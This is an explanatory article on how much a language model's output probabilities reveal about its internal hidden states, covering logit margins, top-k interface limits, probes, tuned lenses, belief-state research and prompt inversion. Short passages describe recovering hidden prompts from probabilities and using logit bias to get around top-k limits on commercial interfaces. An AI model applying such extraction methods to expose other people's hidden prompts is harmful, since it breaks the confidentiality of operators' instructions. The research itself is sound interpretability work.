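# Whether output-distribution measurements can show what a language model internally represents

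## What is measured, and what would it mean for a model to register an instruction?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. To write a reply, the model chooses one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. People who cannot inspect the network can sometimes still obtain the probabilities, so researchers and programmers use them to judge whether a model took in part of its prompt, such as an instruction, a fact or a label that marks who wrote what. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google guide for programmers, presents them as a way to see how the model understands its context.

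Other researchers record the internal vectors that the network computes on its way to the probabilities, and train small classifiers to recover properties of the prompt from those vectors. The two approaches can give different results for the same prompt, because an instruction may change the vectors substantially but barely change the probabilities that researchers chose to check. How much an output measurement can establish depends on how the network computes the probabilities from the vectors. It also depends on what it means for a model to "take in" an instruction, which is not obvious.

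### From prompt to token

Suppose the operator of a chat service gives the model the instruction "reply in French", and a user who wants a one-word answer asks "Is Lyon in France?" The chat format gives each message a *role*. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists developer and system for the operator's instructions (newer models use developer where older ones used system), user for the user's messages, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for results from other programs. Software then joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, typically with special tokens at the boundaries to mark the roles.

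The network, which in nearly all current models is of the type called a transformer, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward step then processes each position by itself. Attention is how three words at the top of the prompt can affect the vector at the very end, where the reply begins. The vector for one token position at one layer is a *hidden state*. Layers change it by addition. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step in a form that amounts to

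h′ = h + F(h)

where h is the hidden state that enters the layer, F(h) is the layer's contribution and h′ is the result. (The formula leaves out the other positions, on which F also depends.) The running sum at a position is the *residual stream*. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

The next token comes from one hidden state only, the last one at the final position. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, set out the usual arithmetic. Call that state h, now a vector of D numbers. The model multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and so obtains V scores, the *logits*: z = Wh. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model long since superseded, V was 100,277 and D was about 4,600 by an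 outside estimate. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum runs over every token b

These V probabilities are the *output distribution* at that position, and the logarithm of any one of them is a *logprob*. The model either draws a token at random according to the distribution or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding).

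Softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, and for any two tokens the gap between their logprobs equals the gap between their logits. When the two tokens are competing answers, such as yes and no, that gap is the *logit margin*. Written with the rows of W, it is

z(yes) − z(no) = (w(yes) − w(no)) · h

so the margin measures h along a single direction out of D. Anyone with the two logprobs can compute it. Dong recommends a version of it for sorting texts into categories: if the top two logprobs lie close together, a person should check the answer. In Dong's illustration the model labels a restaurant comment "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, a probability of about 98%, while "Positive" gets −4.8219, or about 0.8%. The gap of 4.8 is wide, and the answer passes.

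Researchers often take such readings at the first position of the reply (a *first-token measurement*), where no earlier word of the answer can have influenced the distribution. This advantage largely disappears when a model writes out its reasoning before it replies, because the distribution at the start of the visible answer then depends on all the reasoning tokens.

### Who can see what

Customers of several of the strongest commercial models get only text, the lowest level of access. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for programs written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for logprobs and always returns the logprobs field empty. Google used to provide more. Dong's guide, from July 2025, describes up to twenty alternative tokens per position with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's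 developer forum, J_Kvt reported receiving no logprobs from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and a reply said that the 3.X models no longer return them.

The next level is the output distribution, or part of it. According to OpenAI's reference page, a request can return probabilities for at most the twenty most likely tokens at each position, which are called *top-k probabilities*, with k = 20. Here too the newest models are more closed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the request for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this level grey-box access and says that many frontier interfaces expose twenty logits, which is now out of date for some flagship models.

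Full, or white-box, access includes the hidden states and the distribution over all V tokens. The company that built a model has this access, and so does anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own machines. Fedzechkina and colleagues studied three public-weight models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Much of the evidence comparing outputs with internals comes from models of this kind, while the models most people use often provide only text.

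The most common tool for studying hidden states is the *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from h. A linear probe computes a score u · h + c, where training sets the vector u and the constant c. To probe for the French instruction, a researcher would collect hidden states from many prompts with it and many without, fit u and c on some of the prompts, and test the probe on the others. A common measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random prompt with the instruction scores higher than a random prompt without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

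The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's own final step to a hidden state from a middle layer, as though the remaining layers contributed nothing, which gives provisional token scores for each layer. Belrose and colleagues found it unreliable. In two of the models they examined, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-scoring token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. This is partly because a model may encode the same feature differently at different layers, while W fits only the last one. Their *tuned lens* therefore first applies a learned correction, Ah + b, with a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer, trained to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's actual output distribution. It tracks the final predictions much better. But because it is trained to match the model's next-token distribution,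 it could miss information that has little bearing yet on the next token, such as the fact that the reply should be in French, even where a probe might find it.

### Three senses of "registered"

Someone who claims that a model registered "reply in French" could mean any of three things.

In the weakest sense, a model registers an instruction if the instruction is *distinguishable*, meaning that at some layer and position, the hidden state with the instruction differs from the hidden state without it. This is nearly always true at positions after the instruction, because attention carries information forward from the added tokens. A typing error or an extra space would usually pass the same test, so passing it shows very little about whether the model represents French.

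The instruction is *decodable* if a simple classifier, typically a linear probe, can recover it from the hidden states of new prompts. This is a stronger claim, and it depends on the classifier, since a linear probe can miss what a more flexible one would find. It also depends on the comparison prompts. If the word "French" occurs only in the prompts that carry the instruction, the probe may detect the word instead of the instruction. A better set would include prompts such as "the user once studied French", which contain the word but don't ask for a French reply.

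An instruction is *used* if it affects what the model does. If the instruction is to answer in French, the model may answer "oui", or "oui" may only become more likely. Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that a probe shows which information is available in a representation, but not whether the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers erase or alter the relevant direction in the hidden state, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes. Belrose and colleagues test their own lens this way because probes can rely on features that play no part in the model's performance.

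An instruction that is decodable or used must also be distinguishable, since identical hidden states would give identical readings and outputs. But a distinguishable instruction need not be decodable or used, and it can be one without the other. A model may answer in English even though an instruction to use another language is decodable, and it may obey an instruction that a particular probe at a particular layer fails to detect.

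| Measurement, with and without the instruction | Access | What a difference supports |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | Text | Used, visibly |
| Logit margin between two answers | Two logprobs | Used, in the choice between those two answers |
| Top-k or full output distribution | Output probabilities | Used, at least weakly, at that position |
| Logit lens or tuned lens | Hidden states | Distinguishable at that layer; decodable if French tokens reliably gain |
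| Probe | Hidden states | Decodable |
| Intervention on the hidden state | Hidden states, with the power to edit them | Used, and by way of the edited direction |

### A case with three tokens

A hypothetical model with a three-token vocabulary is enough to show how these measurements differ. The question is again whether Lyon is in France, and the instruction raises the logit of "oui" from −3 to −1 and changes nothing else.

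| Token | Logit without | Probability without | Logit with | Probability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 72.7% | 2 | 70.5% |
| no | 1 | 26.8% | 1 | 25.9% |
| oui | −3 | 0.5% | −1 | 3.5% |

Under greedy decoding the model answers "yes" in both conditions, so the text shows no trace of the instruction. The logit for "yes" also stays exactly 1 above the logit for "no". In the full distribution, however, "oui" becomes seven times as likely, and the probability of "yes" falls by about two percentage points. The logit for "yes" is unchanged, but the larger logit for "oui" increases the sum that softmax divides by. Researchers sometimes rescale the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to 1 when they study yes-no questions. This hides both changes, because the probability of "yes" is then 73.1% in both conditions.

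If an interface returned only the top two tokens, their probabilities would still hint at the instruction's effect. They sum to 99.5% without the instruction and 96.5% with it, so three percentage points have moved outside the list. In a three-token vocabulary, that probability can only have gone to "oui", but in a vocabulary of a hundred thousand it could have gone to almost any other tokens.

Repeated sampling can make up for some missing access to a model's output probabilities, provided the service samples its answers at random. In 100 independent samples, the chance of seeing "oui" at least once is about 39% without the instruction and 97% with it. Several hundred samples under each condition would show the difference fairly reliably, but the number needed grows quickly as the probabilities get smaller.

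Because the weights stay fixed, the output distribution is a function of the last hidden state, so two different distributions require two different states. The rise in the probability of "oui" is therefore evidence that the added words changed something inside the model. It does not identify what changed, since a remark that the user grew up in Lyon might also raise "oui" with no instruction in the prompt. On a commercial service, repeated runs of one prompt may not give exactly the same numbers, so the researcher first has to measure how much they vary before attributing a rise to the added words.

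The absence of a shift is much harder to interpret. The model may have computed nothing about language from the instruction. Or the instruction may have moved the last hidden state at right angles to w(yes) − w(no), as happened here, which would leave the margin unchanged. The full distribution would reveal that movement, since Nazir and colleagues prove that it normally determines the last hidden state up to a linear transformation, but a list of the top few tokens might not. Even the full distribution covers only one position. If the user had asked for the capital of France, the answer would begin with "Paris" in either language, and the French might appear only in the words that followed. Information about the instruction could also be present in the middle layers or at earlier positions in the prompt, where a probe could decode it, without reaching the state from which the model computes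 its first token.

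## How much of a hidden state can be read from next-token probabilities?

The full output distribution normally determines the last hidden state up to a linear transformation. Nazir and colleagues proved this as a step towards recovering hidden prompts from probabilities. Recovering the hidden state requires accurate logprobs for thousands of tokens and yields only one of the many vectors a model computes for each prompt.

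### Solving for the last state

Choose any token r as a reference. As with the logit margin, the gap between two logprobs equals the gap between the logits, so for every other token a

log p(a) − log p(r) = z(a) − z(r) = (w(a) − w(r)) · h

The weights w(a) − w(r) are the same for every prompt, so each difference of logprobs, or log-ratio, gives one linear equation in the D numbers of h. Solving for h takes D equations, which require logprobs for D tokens plus the reference token, or D + 1 in all. Together, the equations are y = Ah, where y lists the log-ratios and the rows of A are the differences w(a) − w(r). If A is invertible, h = A⁻¹y.

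An outsider usually doesn't know W and so can't compute A⁻¹, but they can use the list y instead, because it is h in other coordinates. If a linear probe on h has the score u · h + c, then a linear probe on y with v = (A⁻¹)ᵀu has the score v · y + c, which is equal for every prompt. A linear probe on D + 1 exact logprobs can therefore decode anything that a linear probe on the last hidden state can.

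In the three-token model with the French instruction, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the rows of W are w(yes) = (1, 0), w(no) = (0.5, 0) and w(oui) = (0, 1). The state (2, −3) then gives the logits 2, 1 and −3 without the instruction, and (2, −1) gives 2, 1 and −1 with it. An outsider who knows W but sees only logprobs can recover both states by subtracting the logprob of "no" from the other two to get their log-ratios. The log-ratio for "yes" equals 0.5h₁ and is 1 in both prompts, so h₁ is 2 in both. The log-ratio for "oui" equals h₂ − 0.5h₁ and is −4 without the instruction and −2 with it, so h₂ is −3 without the instruction and −1 with it.

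The method requires A to have full rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. If w(oui) were (−1.5, 0), the state (2, −3) would still give the logits 2, 1 and −3, but so would (2, 100), because none of the logits would depend on the second number. A vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens has plenty of rows to choose from, so complete failure is unlikely, but a careless choice can come close to it. Nazir and colleagues got better results from D + 100 random tokens than from the first D in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first D have nearly dependent rows.

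### What the final normalisation removes

In these equations, h is the residual stream after normalisation, just before W multiplies it. The common normalisation method today divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that the division gives every vector the same length and keeps its direction, so all of a model's logits lie on an ellipse. For example, the residual vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) differ only in length, so they give exactly the same probabilities.

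The Llama and Qwen models normalise the final residual vector in a way that removes its length (Xu, 2026, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*). The older Pythia models use layer normalisation, which first subtracts the average of the entries, so any amount added equally to every entry also disappears. If an instruction only lengthened the final residual vector, no output measurement at that position could detect the change, though a probe on the vector before normalisation could.

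### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

Even when W has full rank, moving h changes the logits far more in some directions than in others. The singular value decomposition of W splits the hidden space into D perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value σ, which is how far the logits move when h moves one unit in that direction. An error of size s in the logprobs becomes an error of roughly s/σ in the recovered position along that direction. Rounding to four decimals, as in the logprobs that Dong's guide prints, causes a typical error of 0.00003. This hardly matters where σ is 1, but where σ is 0.00001, the recovered position is off by about 3 units.

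*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the smallest singular values of the unembedding are extremely small, and that some neurons write almost exclusively to the corresponding directions. These neurons still affect the output indirectly, by lengthening the residual vector. Normalisation then shrinks the vector's components in the directions that do affect the logits, so the logits move closer together and the distribution flattens. An observer can see the lower confidence but can't tell which of the directions with tiny singular values caused it.

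In the middle layers, these directions can carry information that the model needs. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values (205 directions in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B). They gave the models passages that contradict well-known facts and checked whether the models preferred the answer in the passage. Then, in layers 20 to 23, they shuffled the components along these 205 directions among the token positions of each prompt. In Qwen3-8B, the share of questions on which the model preferred the passage's answer fell from 0.88 to 0.22, while its accuracy on factual questions about cities, asked without a passage, fell only from 1.00 to 0.99.

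General damage does not fully explain the fall. A control shuffle along directions that W reads more strongly did equal harm to ordinary text prediction, by design, but left the first figure at 0.81. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the figure fell from 0.83 to 0.65. So the models used information from the passage that lay in directions where a logit lens shows almost nothing. Later layers may convert some of this information into a form that W reads, but the last state then contains the converted form and need not contain the original.

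Changing the final state along directions that barely affect the logits can still change the prediction. In ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, Xu replaced the final state's component along the weakest 5% of directions with its average value and compared this with random changes of equal length. The logits moved less than under the random changes, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average. This happens because the distance between two sets of logits counts every token equally, while the prediction depends mainly on the few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the gap between the logits for "cup" and "glass" can reverse the prediction, while a large change among thousands of implausible words has almost no effect. The average comes largely from a minority of texts, however. The weak directions had the larger effect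 on the prediction in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model.

### Twenty logprobs instead of thousands

Truncation usually loses far more information than rounding. Twenty logprobs give nineteen log-ratios, and so nineteen equations for the hidden state. In a model with D = 4,096, that leaves 4,077 dimensions undetermined, constrained only by the fact that no unlisted token is more probable than the twentieth. The twenty tokens also change with the prompt, so the equations involve different directions each time, and a researcher can't simply align them across prompts to train a probe.

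*HALT* (2026) found that a list of the twenty most likely tokens covers between 95 and 99.7% of the probability across twelve language models. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that if an interface returns true logprobs, two distributions that both fit the list can differ on any set of tokens by at most the probability outside the list. So a list may cover 99% of the probability but determine only 19 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions.

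Some interfaces have let callers get around the limit. Nazir and colleagues explain that a caller who can add a bias to a chosen token's logit can search for the smallest bias that makes that token the most likely one, then use that bias to calculate the token's original logprob. Each token takes several requests, and a provider can block the method by removing the bias option.

### Why the output cannot hold more than the state

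Whatever anyone computes from the output distribution, they could also compute from the last hidden state, by first applying W and softmax. It follows that no function of the output can contain more information about the prompt than the state it came from. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. If Y is a property of the prompt, such as the presence of the French instruction, and I measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, then

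I(Y; anything computed from p) ≤ I(Y; p) ≤ I(Y; h)

The second ≤ becomes an equality with exact logprobs and full rank, because h and p then determine each other. A top-20 list or a single logit margin can lose a lot of information.

The inequality compares the best possible ways of reading a property from the hidden state and from the output probabilities, and an actual probe may be far from the best. For example, a linear probe on h is bad at detecting when the model is undecided between "yes" and "no", because the undecided cases lie between the confident yeses and the confident noes, and a linear score can only separate one side from the other. A small gap between the two logprobs identifies these cases. If an output measure beats a linear probe in an experiment, that is evidence that the probe was the wrong kind for the property, and it doesn't violate the inequality.

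The model computes the last state from the hidden states in the layer below, at the final position and all earlier ones, so those states together hold at least as much about the prompt as the last state does. A single vector in a middle layer may hold less, because attention can still add information from other positions. First-token logprobs cannot recover information that the model did not carry into the last state, however many are collected.

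### Two prompts with the same next-token distribution

It can be useful for a model to compute things that don't affect the next token, because they may affect later ones. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an artificial source of text called the Zero-One-Random process. It repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, producing, for example, 011010011. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which of the three steps comes next. The observer's probabilities for the three steps, given the bits seen so far, form the *belief state*.

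Suppose the observer sees 01. Neither bit can be random, because a random bit always comes after a fixed 1 and before a fixed 0. So the pair was the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, and a random bit is next. If the observer sees 10 instead, the pair is equally likely to be the fixed 1 followed by a random 0 or a random 1 followed by the fixed 0. The next bit is certainly 0 in the first case and certainly 1 in the second.

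| Bits seen | Belief that the next step is fixed 0 / fixed 1 / random | Next bit is 0 | Next two are 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three belief states give 50/50 for the next bit, so a perfect predictor would have the same output distribution in each. However, the continuation 00 has probability 1/2 after 01 and 0 after 10. A researcher can expose this difference using only next-token probabilities by appending a 0 to both sequences and reading the distribution again. The next bit is certain to be 0 after 010 and 1 after 100.

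*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) writes the next-token probabilities as the belief state multiplied by a matrix with one row per hidden step. Here the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the two fixed steps and (1/2, 1/2) for the random step. The third row is the average of the first two, so certainty about the random step gives the same next-token probabilities as an even split between the two fixed steps, and one can't recover the belief state by reversing the multiplication.

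Appending text also works for ordinary prompts. If a reply would begin with "Paris" whether or not it is in French, the distribution after "Paris" may show whether the model is about to continue in French. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) took such measurements on a large scale in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built tables of logits with a row for each prompt and columns for the tokens that might follow each of up to 10,000 continuations. In a wide range of models, tables of much lower rank approximated these well, so a fairly short list of numbers per prompt predicts most of what the model would do after any of the continuations. They also generated coherent replies to a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated, nonsensical prompts. A moderate number of continuations may therefore reveal much of what separates two prompts. But the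 approximation is good on average, and it could miss a rare instruction with a narrow effect.

### Belief states in trained transformers

The Zero-One-Random process shows what a perfect predictor has to keep track of. To test whether a trained network does the same, Shai and colleagues used a harder source, the Random-Random-XOR process. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-bit probabilities. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 64 numbers per hidden state on such sequences, then fitted a linear map from its residual stream to the correct belief states.

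The map failed on the final layer and on every other layer taken alone. It succeeded only when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector. Distances between the recovered belief states closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched distances between next-bit probabilities (R² = 0.31). In a simpler process called Mess3, where each belief state has its own next-token distribution, the final layer did contain the belief states.

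Shai and colleagues fitted the map to the true belief states, so the first R² would be high whenever the fit succeeded. The second is low largely because many belief states in this process give the same next-bit prediction. The evidence is that the fit succeeded, because next-bit probabilities alone could not have supplied the information it recovered. The researchers did not test whether the network uses the belief states. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. A linear map's failure on one layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks the information.

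The final layer did not have to lose the distinctions either. With two tokens in the vocabulary there is only one log-ratio, so the distribution fixes one direction out of 64, and the other 63 could still separate the belief states. A language model whose vocabulary far exceeds D has no such spare directions. If W has full rank and two prompts give exactly the same probabilities for every token, their last normalised states are identical, and any remaining difference between the prompts must lie in earlier layers, at other positions or in what the normalisation removed.

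Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources of this kind, most of them new and so unlikely to be in the training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the probes recovered the belief states more accurately than is possible from the true next-letter probabilities alone. Results varied for a third family, and the fourth was Mess3, where no such advantage is possible. When the researchers replaced the belief state in the later layers with a different one, the models' predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief state.

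In most cases, a tuned lens trained on the true probabilities also predicted the next letter better from hidden states than the model's own output did, so the output didn't make full use of the information in the layers. These results don't conflict with the recovery theorem, because the comparison was with the ideal probabilities of two or three letters. The model's actual distribution covers its whole vocabulary, and the tiny probabilities of irrelevant tokens could still contain traces of the belief state. It is also unknown whether the part of the belief state that doesn't affect the next letter influences later ones.

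### When two distributions are almost the same

In practice, two distributions p and q are rarely exactly equal, and researchers more often find that they are close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all tokens a of p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)), which is 0 when p and q are equal. Since p(a) multiplies each term, a token that has very low probability under p contributes very little.

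Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models with nearly equal output distributions need not have nearly equivalent hidden states. Earlier theorems had established that if two models of this type give exactly equal distributions for every input, and their vectors span the whole hidden space, then their last hidden states are equal up to an invertible linear map. But for any KL divergence above zero, however small, there are two models at least that close whose hidden states no linear map can match.

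The proof constructs such a pair of models. In the first, each label (or token) has a row in W. The rows all have length ρ but point in different directions, and each input's state lies closest to the row of its correct label. The second model assigns the same rows to different labels, so two labels that were neighbours in the first model may be far apart in the second. Each input's state moves with its label's row, keeping the same angle to it. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all their probability on the correct label, so the divergence shrinks towards 0 while the states do not change. In a simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of states, which is 1 if they are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

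The two models rank the wrong labels differently, and KL divergence almost ignores this difference. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a stricter measure, the log-likelihood variance distance. It rescales the two models' logprobs, measures how much their difference varies across inputs and across labels, and takes the worst case, so an unlikely label counts as much as a likely one. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two sets of hidden states is at most 2Dε, under conditions that rule out degenerate models. This bound is informative only if 2Dε is below 1. For D = 4,096, that requires ε below about 0.00012, which separately trained language models are unlikely to reach.

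To test whether training can produce a similar rearrangement, the researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with hidden states of only two numbers so that they could plot them. Two training runs ended with nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18. In one, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other between the automobiles and the horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' states was 0.55. This is the same kind of rearrangement as in the proof, but the divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small. The experiment therefore shows that equally good models can arrange their states differently, but not that models with nearly equal distributions do so. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks had more similar distributions and more similar states, so large models with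 similar distributions may have more similar states than the theorem guarantees.

In a follow-up closer to practical use, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) trained student networks to imitate a teacher that classified pictures of birds. Linear probes on the teacher's states identified attributes such as crest colour with an accuracy of 0.92. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than the teacher (0.93 against 0.91), but probes on their states identified the attributes with an accuracy of only 0.06, against 0.03 for guessing. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, probe accuracy was 0.72 to 0.75. These students were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the unlikely labels. It does show that a network can reproduce another's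 answers while losing almost everything a linear probe could find in the original. The researchers have not yet repeated the experiment with language models.

Both papers compare two models, but the weakness of KL divergence also matters when comparing two prompts in one model. Suppose an instruction raises the probability of "oui" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, at the expense of the top token. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.0001, which most researchers would treat as no change. But the logprob of "oui" has risen by 4.6, and the last hidden state has changed enough to produce that rise. Comparing logprobs token by token would reveal the rise, provided the interface returns a logprob for "oui".

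## What do the top-k probabilities reveal about a prompt?

Theory is little help in predicting which properties of a prompt can be recovered from a few dozen probabilities, so researchers have tested this experimentally. They take prompts whose contents they know and measure how much a trained classifier, or a second language model, can infer about them from the first model's probabilities.

### Properties of an image behind a one-word answer

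Fedzechkina and colleagues showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was present. Their main test used CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. Each question described one object, the target, using just enough words to single it out, such as "yellow sphere" or "gray rubber cube". The question named some of the target's properties, left out others, and did not ask about the background objects.

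The researchers then trained linear probes to recover these properties from what the model had computed for the first token of its reply. Some probes received hidden states and others the logits of k tokens. A third group received tuned-lens trajectories, which are the provisional logits for "yes" and "no" at every layer. All versions of an image went into the same part of the data, so no probe could score well by memorising pictures. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

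| What the probe received | Target's colour (accuracy) | Target's shape (accuracy) | Number of background objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens trajectory of "yes" and "no" | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| Top two logits ("yes" and "no") | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.78 |
| All spellings of "yes" and "no" (10 to 13 logits) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
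| About as many logits as the model has layers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1.51 |
| Twice as many | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Fifteen times as many | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Only the 20 highest logits for each question (best result) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.55 |

The three models have between 33 and 41 layers, so one logit per layer amounts to a few dozen logits. These revealed the target's colour almost as well as the best hidden state did, but the two logits that determine the answer revealed almost nothing about the colour. The other models followed the same pattern, though Llama-3.2-11B needed two logits per layer. Its colour accuracy was 0.60 with one logit per layer and 0.75 with two, compared with 0.78 for hidden states.

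Some of this success may come from the words of the question. If the question mentions a yellow sphere, a probe can get the colour right without any information from the picture. The question always names the shape, so the shape column can't show whether the probe relied on the question or the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore scored named and unnamed properties separately. Probes did better on the named ones, but they also recovered unnamed colours, sizes and materials with high accuracy, even from fewer logits than the model has layers. The model's first-token logits therefore contain details of the picture that the question doesn't mention.

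The logits retained less information about background objects. With about one logit per layer, the probe's average error in counting them was 1.51, not much better than the 2.00 from always guessing the middle of the range. With the hidden state, the error was 0.60. The trajectory has two numbers per layer. The same number of final logits predicted the target's colour better than the trajectory did (0.85 against 0.62), but the background count slightly worse (an average error of 1.27 against 1.13). The results were similar for ordinary photographs. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states detected whether a person was in the picture with 0.94 accuracy, where chance is 0.50. Accuracy was 0.50 with the top two logits, 0.73 with two logits per layer, and 0.92 with thirteen per layer.

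The researchers also added visual noise to the images, which often changed the answer from "yes" to "no". They describe the amount of noise as highly predictable even from the top two logits, but for Qwen3-VL-8B on CLEVR, the probe's squared error fell only from 1.00 to 0.78 with two logits, and then to 0.08 with about one per layer. Two logits can therefore predict a property poorly even when it affects the answer.

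### Which tokens, as well as how many

Colour accuracy fell from 0.84 to at most 0.48 when the probe received only the top 20 logits instead of 35 or 40, but the smaller number is only part of the reason. In the main experiments, "top k" meant a fixed set of tokens, those that reached the highest logits anywhere in the training data. The probe received the logits of these same tokens for every image, even when some of them were very unlikely. In the top-20 test, the list changed with each question, as it does on a commercial interface. Tokens outside the list were assigned the lowest visible logit, so the probe could no longer distinguish a token that had just missed the list from one that was far below it. A fixed set of roughly 20 logits, about half the number of layers, was enough to recover unnamed properties well, so the changing list probably lowered accuracy more than the smaller number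 did.

A researcher who can choose the tokens is therefore in a better position than one who receives only the top twenty. Open serving software often gives this choice. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists several such programs, including SGLang, which can return logprobs for tokens the caller specifies. Commercial services offer less. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the model endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned logprobs, for between 5 and 20 tokens per position.

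These results show that any claim that a model did not register something depends on k and on which tokens were measured. A researcher who tested Qwen3-VL-8B for colour using only the "yes" and "no" logits would have found an accuracy of 0.14, against 0.12 for guessing, and could reasonably have concluded that the model had discarded the colour by the time it answered. Adding a few dozen more logits from the same position in the same run raises the accuracy to 0.84. A negative result therefore applies only to the tokens and the kind of probe tested, whereas a positive result also holds for any longer list that contains those tokens, because the probe can ignore the extra logits.

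A common safeguard is to report how much probability the list covers. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probability of the valid answers among the top five tokens and excludes cases with a sum below 0.90 from analyses that need the whole distribution. Coverage varies considerably. *HALT* found at least 95% of the probability in the top twenty tokens, but *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* reports that an average of 17.6% lay outside the top twenty in a small Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematics. Requiring a minimum coverage helps when estimating how often the model would give each answer, but it does not justify concluding that information is absent. "Yes" and "no" may cover nearly all the probability while the colour shows up in the logits of tokens that the model would almost never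 produce.

Small differences between lists also need to be checked against chance. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw each token's logprob fluctuate around an average. To detect changes to a model, they average each token's logprob over repeated requests and compare the averages from two periods. They shuffle the requests between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large. In tests on open models, with ten requests on each side, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The same test could compare a prompt with and without an instruction, and a significant gap would show that the instruction made the outputs distinguishable.

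### Recovering the words of the prompt

Researchers have also trained a second language model, here called a reader, to reconstruct the whole prompt from the first model's probabilities, whereas a probe can only look for a property the researcher has thought of in advance. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach with a reader trained on more than two million instructions. From the complete distribution at a single position, it recovered 27% of unseen prompts word for word on Llama 2 7B and 23% on the chat version. A reader given the chat model's text instead of its probabilities recovered none exactly.

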